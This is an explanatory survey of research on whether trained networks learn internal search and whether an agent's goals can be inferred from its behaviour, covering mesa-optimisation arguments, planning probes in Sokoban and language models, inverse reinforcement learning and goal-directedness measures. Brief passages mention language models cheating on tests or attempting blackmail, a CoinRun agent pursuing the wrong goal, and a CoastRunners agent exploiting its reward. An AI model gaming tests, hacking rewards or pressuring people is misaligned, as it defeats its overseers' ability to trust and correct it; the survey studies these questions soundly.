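Without a theorem, the case for search rests on what training is likely to produce. Hubinger and colleagues argue that search becomes more useful as the environment becomes more varied. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has *P* bits to spend on *N* situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spend them all on tuning the system's responses, which gives each situation *P*/*N* bits. Or it can spend some of them, *f*(*x*), on producing a system that searches for itself and adds *x* bits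 in whatever situation it meets. Each situation then receives

(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

Suppose that *P* is 1,000 and that a system able to add *x* bits costs 10*x*² bits to produce. The best division is then:

| Situations *N* | Best *x* | Bits per situation | Bits per situation without search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

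Search barely helps with 20 situations, but with 1,000, the best use of the whole training budget is to develop the ability to search. Hubinger and colleagues compare plants, whose behaviour evolution had to fix in advance, with humans, who can work out what to do in places their ancestors never saw.

They call this a toy model, and its most doubtful assumption is that no two situations share a policy. A thermostat's rule, "on when cold, off when warm", works in thousands of rooms, so its *N* is effectively 1. The argument is strong only where good rules of thumb don't carry over between situations.

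Their other argument is that compression could favour search. Suppose a system must solve one maze with 10,000 junctions, each offering two ways on. Storing the route takes 10,000 bits. A general program that explores a maze square by square until it finds the exit could be shorter, and its length wouldn't grow with the maze. If training favours short descriptions, it might therefore produce a program that can solve any maze, even though it trained on only one.

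But the stored route is faster to use, so a training process that penalises running time would favour it. Hubinger and colleagues speculate that the smallest circuit of simple logic gates that solves a problem can never be an optimiser. They also doubt that training would always find a search algorithm, even where one would score well, because training usually improves a network by small changes and part of a search algorithm may be no better than none. However, a system that can store intermediate results has more time to search, and a system that has to predict people may learn to search because people do.

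### Hard puzzles need computation

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) cites Joseph Culberson's 1997 proof that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete.

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. A problem in this class is PSPACE-complete if every other problem in the class can be quickly translated into it. Deciding whether a Sokoban level has a solution is PSPACE-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, although nobody has proved it. If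 they are right, a system that solves every solvable level, however large, needs computation that eventually outgrows any fixed power of the level's size.

The Sokoban result is about how much computation a good player needs, so it doesn't show that the player must search. The forum post *LLMs and computation complexity* mentions the task of applying SHA1, a standard function for scrambling data, 500 times in a row. The obvious way to do this takes 500 steps, and doubling the repetitions doubles the work, but no step involves comparing alternatives.

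The result also concerns levels of unlimited size. On an 8×8 board with fixed walls and targets, the player and four boxes can be arranged in at most about 38 million ways, so a table with the best move for each would fit in ten megabytes. Someone would have to compute the table in advance, but a system using it would only have to look up moves. Tables become impractical when the walls vary, as in the argument from compression. Reliability usually means only solving most levels, so a reliable system may not have to solve the worst cases.

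A system must search when a problem has no structure to exploit. To open a lock with 1,000 equally likely combinations and no clues, it has to try them one by one, which takes about 500 attempts on average. But those attempts take place in the world, so even here the system needs no internal search.

Networks do seem to need more computation for harder tasks. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it extra computation before it committed to pushing a box. Training had rewarded this behavior.

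### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Bush and colleagues examined the same type of network, which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has no built-in planner or world model. It keeps a grid of numbers that matches the board and updates the grid three times before each move. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning on 250 million moves.

They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They tested each part of this definition separately.

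To find the plans, they trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes could also predict that neither would happen. Each probe's input was only the 32 numbers that a layer of the network stored for that square. These probes did far better than probes given the board itself, so the network had already computed much of the answer. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

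Several paths grew at once over successive updates, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Making the network wait for five moves gave it 15 extra updates, and the arrows became better predictions of what it later did.

They then altered the plans. They designed 25 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and another 25 in which a box could reach its target by a short or a long route. Rotations and reflections turned each set into 200 levels. Left alone, the network took the short route. The researchers edited the grid so that the squares on the short route read "never", and added an arrow pointing along the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using probes with random parameters:

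| Layer edited | Player takes long route | Same, random edit | Box takes long route | Same, random edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The effects of the random edits varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, but the gap is large in most columns. The edits supplied only the beginning of the long route, and in the examples Bush and colleagues show, the network filled in the rest, as we would expect if it was working out a route rather than recalling one.

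The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker. It consists mainly of examples in which the network first formed an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain how this could happen. The researchers partly decoded a Sokoban network and found that it stores each direction of movement in its own grids. The connections between these grids encode how each action changes a position, and the network uses them to extend a path one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which make paths less likely to cross them.

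So the network contains and uses part of a transition model, although nobody trained it to predict anything. Whether it also searches depends on how strictly we define search. It rejects blocked routes and can switch to others, but no one has shown that it lists complete plans and scores each one. It also doesn't meet Wentworth's stricter notion of search, because it handles only one kind of goal, pushing boxes onto targets.

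Bush and colleagues add evidence from copies of the network saved every million moves over the first 50 million moves of training. Copies whose plans the probes could read more accurately also solved more additional levels when given extra time to compute. The same type of network plays Sokoban better than MuZero, which searches an explicit learned model with a hand-written algorithm, so engineers don't need to build in search to get strong play.

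These results show that planning can emerge, but they don't show that it must. Sokoban is unusually well suited to planning because each move affects only neighbouring squares and the network's grid matches the board. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man and in a different type of Sokoban network, but leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

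### Look-ahead in a single pass

A network that chooses a chess move in a single pass can still consider future moves within that pass, so its good play isn't proof that search is unnecessary. Hubinger and colleagues guessed in 2019 that a network trained to play chess well without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like tree search. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found learned look-ahead inside a chess-playing network. This supports the guess, although Bush and colleagues note that Jenner's study did not investigate whether the network could plan more generally. Finding look-ahead in one network also doesn't show that another network of the same strength has it.

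The number of layers limits how far ahead one pass can look, but training seems to limit it further. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tests transformers on planning tasks that they can't solve above chance without looking several steps ahead, and gives them no written or supervised intermediate steps. The networks discovered deeper strategies than earlier work had suggested. But they fell well short of small networks that Saparov and colleagues had trained on a mixture of easy and hard cases, which planned at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly. The easy cases let those networks improve in small steps during training. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' worry that training may fail to find a search algorithm even when a network has the capacity for it.

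### Rhymes and articles

Researchers can't draw a language model's plans as arrows on a board, so most experiments test whether a model prepares for a particular word before writing it. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model represented the word "rabbit" before it began the second line. Editing that representation changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

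Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define planning by two conditions. A representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word (forward planning), and must also cause it to write a context that suits the word (backward planning). Being able to decode the future word isn't enough, because a program that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict many steps ahead without planning anything.

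Hanna and Ameisen tested models from the Qwen-3 family on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must write "an" if it is going to say "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, and they found features (recurring patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning) for the word "accountant" inside it. Switching such features off made "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold corrected many of the models' mistakes.

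In couplets, by contrast, the models Hanna and Ameisen tested seem to write most of the second line without a plan, then look back for the rhyme sound when the end is near. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another sound, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhymes. But the words they wrote under this steering didn't make the new rhyme more likely, as a steered model was just as likely to end the original second line with it. In a few cases the largest model did prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night".

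Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes could read a couplet's coming rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations there with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme to match, up to 63% of the time. Because they tested only five pairs of prompts, the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 78%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B the same edit did almost nothing, while editing the last word of the first line worked well. Those models had information about the rhyme at the line break but didn't use it there. *What's the plan?* (2026) also intervenes on a single word or line break. According to Ma and Rui, it finds that most open models up to about 30 billion parameters rely on the last word.

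Even the positive results are better evidence of targets than of search. A model that represents "rabbit" and writes towards it is preparing for a chosen word, but neither Hanna and Ameisen's tests nor Ma and Rui's show whether it first compared "rabbit" with other words. The models tested were also much smaller than the largest systems now in use, so the results provide little evidence about those systems, except that planning increased with size.

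Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason language models plan so little. In ordinary training, a model predicts each word of a text that someone else wrote, so preparing badly for a later word doesn't change the text it has to continue. If it fails to predict "an", the text supplies "an" anyway. The Sokoban network, by contrast, had to continue from wherever its own pushes had left the boxes. If this explanation is right, language models trained by reinforcement learning on their own output should plan more.

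Models that write out their reasoning may not need to plan far ahead internally. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tries to predict a model's final answer from its activations while it reasons. On simple tasks, the early activations may already contain a signal of the answer. On tasks that combine several steps, the activations are nearly useless for predicting the answer until the last one or two steps of the reasoning.

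### A lookup table of circuits

*LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, a LessWrong post of March 2026, observes that language models have become very capable without behaving much like optimisers. Its author would have predicted in 2019 that systems this capable would pursue their goals ruthlessly. The post proposes that a language model is instead a huge collection of small circuits, each performing a short calculation. In this account, the model stores the circuits in overlapping form and picks one by quickly matching it to features of the problem. Each circuit produces output that the others can use.

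On this view, we should expect a model that fails at a problem to try another stored strategy instead of using the details of the failure to design a better one. The author reports seeing this often, and similarly interprets cases of models cheating on tests or trying blackmail as opportunistic attempts with no larger plan. This evidence is informal, and the post includes no experiment that examines a model's internals.

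Much of the argument depends on how little information passes from one word to the next. The author estimates that each written token, a word or part of one, carries about ten bits, which would leave little room for the intermediate results of a search. The author compares a model's reasoning to a row of copies of one person, each of whom hears what the previous copy said, thinks for a moment and adds a word. Several commenters objected that this leaves out attention, the mechanism by which a transformer reads its own earlier activations. Through attention, a decision made in an early layer at one word is available to later layers at every following word, even if it is never written in the text.

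Another commenter noted that enough shallow circuits, suitably combined, can carry out any program, so a system made of shallow parts could still search. Others drew a comparison with people, who reason deliberately even though their individual thoughts may also come from crude mechanisms. The author had already conceded that long chains of reasoning might make the whole theory irrelevant, and put the truth at about 55% "LLMs are agents" and 45% "LLMs are stochastic parrots", meaning systems that merely recombine likely text.

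One reply suggested why training might produce such a collection. Evolution keeps a mutation if it helps over a whole lifetime, so every use of a general learning method counts in its favour. Training adjusts a network to do slightly better on each example, which favours local fixes even when a general method would eventually work better. If this is right, training would miss search algorithms for much the same reason that Hubinger and colleagues gave.

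The disagreement is partly about where to look for search. A model that writes down one approach, tests it and then tries another generates and evaluates candidates, even if each step comes from a stored circuit. This counts as search if the results affect what the model does next. Experimenters could test this as Bush and colleagues did, by changing the recorded result of one attempt and seeing whether the model's next choice changes accordingly.

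## Whether behaviour reveals goals

A system that searches has to score its candidates against some standard, and the agent-structure conjecture holds that this standard is a goal stored inside the system. The recovery theorems can't test this. Richens and colleagues describe their theorem as one side of a triangle. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the environment. *Inverse reinforcement learning* derives the goal from a policy and a model of the environment. The theorem derives a model of the environment from a policy and goals supplied by the experimenter, so it leaves open whether the agent has goals of its own.

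Inverse reinforcement learning is the obvious tool for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour, but many goals will usually fit that behaviour, even when the observer knows the environment perfectly and sees everything the agent does.

### Rewards that explain an always-on heater

Inverse reinforcement learning represents a goal as a *reward function*, which in its simplest form assigns a number to each state. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make an observed policy optimal. There can be many, a problem they called degeneracy. They suggested choosing a reward function that makes the observed policy beat its alternatives by as much as possible.

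Take the two-state room, and suppose an agent keeps the heater on whether the room is cold or warm. Let *w* and *c* be its rewards for a warm and a cold room, and let D be the difference in total future reward between starting warm and starting cold. Switching on makes warmth more likely in both states, so always-on is optimal as long as D isn't negative. With the heater always on, the chance of warmth next is 0.9 from a warm room and 0.8 from a cold one, so

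D = (*w* − *c*) / (1 − 0.1γ)

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on a reward one step later. The denominator is always positive, so the observer learns only that *w* is at least as large as *c*.

Rewards for warm and cold of 1 and 0, 100 and 99, or 5 and 5 all fit this condition. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) treat the first two pairs as the same goal, because they differ only by a constant and lead to the same choices in every environment. But an agent with a reward of 5 everywhere does equally well whatever it does, so every policy is optimal. No further observation can rule out a constant reward, so Amin and Singh ask the observer to identify only the rewards of agents that aren't indifferent to everything.

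The problem of the constant reward disappears if we assume a *maximum-entropy* agent, which makes mistakes but chooses better actions more often. With a constant reward, such an agent would switch the heater on half the time, so one that switches it on nine times in ten can't have a constant reward. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this framework to show that rewards can sometimes be identified. But the inference depends on the observer being right about how the agent makes mistakes.

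### What several environments fix

When rewards are defined over more than two states, behaviour in one environment can be consistent with substantively different reward functions. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze takes the shortest path to a square *x* from wherever it starts. It may value only *x*, or it may also value another square *y* that lies on some of the shortest paths. An observer can find out which by moving the walls. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that it values *y*. In another, it prefers *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4, which gives the observer an idea of their relative values.

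An experimenter who can set the transition probabilities freely needs very few environments to find the states an agent values most and least. To compare two states, the experimenter makes one action keep the agent where it is and another move it to the other state. An agent that stays in a warm room and leaves a cold one values warmth at least as much as cold. The experimenter can test many pairs in one environment, so each environment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and the same procedure finds the worst.

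The experimenter then offers a gamble, much like the lottery tickets in Nayebi's theorem. Suppose a room can also be mild. The agent can stay in the mild room for ever, or accept a probability α of a permanently cold room and 1 − α of a permanently warm one. If it is indifferent at α = 0.3, a mild room is worth 0.7 on a scale from cold at 0 to warm at 1. The experimenter can test all the remaining states at once, and each round halves the range in which each state's indifference point could lie. For 16 states, the experimenter needs four environments to identify the best state, four to identify the worst, and seven more to estimate the values of the rest to within 0.01.

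Real experimenters have less control. Amin and Singh also simulated an agent in a 10×10 grid where they could only add or remove walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the others were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best combination of maze and settings they tried gave an estimate that was wrong by more than 5 for at least one square.

All of this assumes that the agent chooses optimally. Richens and colleagues see a parallel with their own theorem, in which an observer needs several goals to determine the environment, much as an observer here needs several environments to determine the reward. But their theorem still holds when the agent fails fairly often, whereas Amin and Singh's procedure can go wrong if the agent takes a bad gamble.

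### A perfectly bad planner

If the agent may be irrational, the observer has to infer from its policy both what it wants and how it turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model how an agent turns wants into actions as a *planner*, meaning any function that takes a reward and returns a policy. They prove that for every policy and every reward, some planner returns that policy when given that reward. The proof is simple, because a planner can ignore its reward and always return the same policy.

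Here are four explanations of the always-on heater, with what each predicts if an electrician swaps the effects of "on" and "off":

| Planner | Reward | Original room | Swapped room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picks the best policy | 1 for warm, 0 for cold | Always on | Always off |
| Picks the worst policy | −1 for warm, 0 for cold | Always on | Always off |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for switching on, 0 for switching off | Always on | Always on |
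| Ignores the reward | 0 everywhere | Always on | Always on |

Watching the agent in the swapped room can rule out the last two rows as written, although an observer could still claim that the agent ignores rewards and follows a separate fixed rule for each room. The top two rows predict the same behaviour in every possible environment, because the perverse planner and the reversed reward cancel out. More observation therefore can't distinguish an agent that wants warmth from one that hates warmth and always chooses what it likes least.

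Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the perverse planner. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only two minus signs to that program. Explanations that ignore the reward are also close to the shortest possible, because any explanation has to contain enough information to generate the policy. The result applies only to programming languages that can express basic operations such as negation briefly, since one can devise a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

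The shortest program for a policy may itself contain a planner and a reward, as in the argument that planners are shorter than lookup tables. But the same program also fits the explanation that ignores rewards, if all of it is counted as the planner. So an observer may have good reason to believe that a short program is searching and still need a convention for which part of it to call the goal.

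Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, more informally, that the sensible account of a human being is far from the simplest. It would have to specify every bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

The ambiguity between the top two rows doesn't affect predictions of what the agent will do, but it matters to someone who wants to help. Suppose a helper controls the heater in a cold room for one step, and the owner might want either warmth or cold. The better choice succeeds with probability 0.8 and the worse with 0.2, so guessing wrong lowers the chance of success by 0.6. Tossing a coin lowers it by 0.3 on average, whichever the owner wants, and no strategy guarantees a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem of this form, under which any policy's worst-case loss is at least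 half the largest possible loss.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) concludes that observers need "normative assumptions" to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, such as that people aren't systematically trying to get what they dislike. People routinely agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so they must share assumptions of this kind that didn't come from observation alone.

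### Consistent preferences as a description

Decision theorists have another way to infer goals from choices. A *representation theorem* shows that if an agent's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, the agent behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, given some beliefs and utilities. The best known, by the statistician Leonard Savage, requires among other things that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The beliefs are derived from choices between bets. For example, someone who would rather have £1 if it rains tomorrow than £1 if a fair coin lands heads behaves as if the chance of rain were above one half.

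The theorem constructs the beliefs and utilities from the preferences. Saying that such an agent maximises expected utility therefore describes its preferences without revealing anything about what happens inside it.

The beliefs also don't have to be true, because an observer who sets the utility of every outcome to zero can fit them even to an agent that acts at random. Richens and colleagues add that most current AI systems don't satisfy Savage's conditions, and that the theorem requires a ranking of all the options, whereas a policy shows only which option the agent prefers most.

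Even when a unique probability can be inferred from someone's choices, that probability can depend on a convention. Suppose someone is indifferent between £1 if it rains and £1 if it stays dry. Their probability of rain is one half if £1 is worth the same to them in both cases, but one third if it is worth twice as much on a wet day. Savage's probabilities are unique only because his representation gives each prize the same value whatever the weather.

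### Predicting decisions after a change

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute beliefs and goals to anything if doing so helps us predict its behaviour. They assume that an AI system acts as if it had a causal model and chose whatever maximises expected utility in that model, but make no claim about its mechanism. They also assume that the model is right about the effects of every decision in the training environment. They then ask what an observer who has watched the system only in that environment can predict about its decisions after a distribution shift.

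In their example, the system chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. These are the results in training, where patients have either a lower or a higher level of blood pressure:

| Treatment | Higher, recovers | Higher, doesn't | Lower, recovers | Lower, doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 40% |

B cures 60% of patients and A cures 40%, so the system chooses B. Now suppose that every patient also takes a drug that sets blood pressure to the higher level. Nothing changes for the 40% who already had that level. The data don't show how the other 60% would respond at the higher level, so the system could believe that anything from none to all of them would recover. Its estimate of the cure rate could be anywhere from 20% to 80% for A and from 40% to 100% for B. Bellot and colleagues construct one model in which B cures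 80% and A cures 20%, and another in which A cures 80% and B cures 40%. Both fit the training data exactly, so the observer can't predict which treatment the system will choose.

The prediction becomes possible if the shift changes less. With the same recovery rates at the higher level, the observer can rule out treatment A if more than two thirds of the training patients already have that level. The general theorem gives an exact condition for when the data exclude a decision. Observing the system in several environments narrows the range further.

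For the original figures, weaker knowledge widens the range of possible beliefs:

| What the observer knows | B worse than A by up to | B better than A by up to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone will have the higher level | 40 points | 80 points |
| 90% of patients will have the higher level, for unknown reasons | 55 | 100 |
| Everyone will have the higher level, but the system pursues its own idea of health, which counts at least 90% of recovered patients as healthy | 64 | 82 |
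| Blood pressure will change somehow | 100 | 100 |

The result in the last row holds for any environment and any data. If the system knows only that some variable's behaviour will change, and the observer knows no more than that, the observer cannot rule out any decision.

Behaviour does not reveal some beliefs even without a shift. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair if, in the system's own model, its expected benefit to a person would be the same had that person belonged to another group. They prove that any observed behaviour is compatible both with a system that believes its decisions are perfectly fair and with one that believes their expected benefit would differ greatly by group.

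Something close to the third row of the table has happened in a trained system. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, in levels where the coin it had to collect was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully but mostly ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. Collecting the coin and reaching the end had called for the same behaviour in training, so records of the training levels couldn't have distinguished the two goals. The new levels did, as Amin and Singh's new mazes do. But the failure doesn't show that the agent had stored "reach the end" as a goal, because a learned habit of moving right would produce much the same result.

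In a different, earlier case that Armstrong and Mindermann mention, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles, crashing as it collected points, instead of finishing the course. Its designers had rewarded the wrong thing, and it pursued that reward successfully.

### Measures of goal-directedness

Researchers have tried to avoid asking which goal an agent has by measuring how strongly its behaviour points towards any given goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, which is roughly how much better we predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues the goal, with some mistakes, than by assuming that it chooses at random. In a cold room, an agent that switches the heater on nine times in ten scores 0.53 bits for the goal of warmth. One that always switches it on scores 1 bit,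 and one that tosses a coin scores 0. The method also works when the tester has only a set of candidate goals. A reflex rule, a lookup table and a planner with the same policy get the same score.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) instead compares two ways of generating policies, one more goal-directed than the other. A policy's score is its probability under the more goal-directed method divided by its probability under the less goal-directed one. In the two-state room, the more goal-directed method could pick random rewards for warm and cold and then use the best policy for them, while the other could pick one of the four fixed policies at random. Always-on then has a probability of 1/2 under the first method and 1/4 under the second, so it scores 2. The policy "on when cold, off when warm" scores 0, because no preference between warm and cold makes it the only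 best policy. If the rewards could include the cost of fuel, this policy would be a sensible way to save money and its score would rise.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an LLM agent's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means no better than random. Suppose an agent has to build a tower from blocks. Random stacking gives 20 centimetres, its skill at measuring and stacking blocks would allow 60, and it builds 50. It has covered 30 of the 40 centimetres between random and full use, so it scores 0.75. An unskilled agent that does its best can score 1. But the tester sets the task, so an agent devoted to some other goal would get a low score.

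Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and propose studying how it emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. The fuel example supports part of their case, since the score depends on which rewards the tester allows. But once the tester has fixed the candidate goals, the environment and the standard of comparison, anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same number.

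They also hold that if we define goals by an agent's mechanism, it is hard to say where goals begin and end. The reflex thermostat and the planning thermostat, for example, both contain the number 20, and changing it to 18 makes either one keep the room cooler. But if "on" starts to cool the room, only a planner that revises its estimates will find another way to reach 20 degrees. We could count the number as a goal in both devices, or only in the one that can change its means to reach it.
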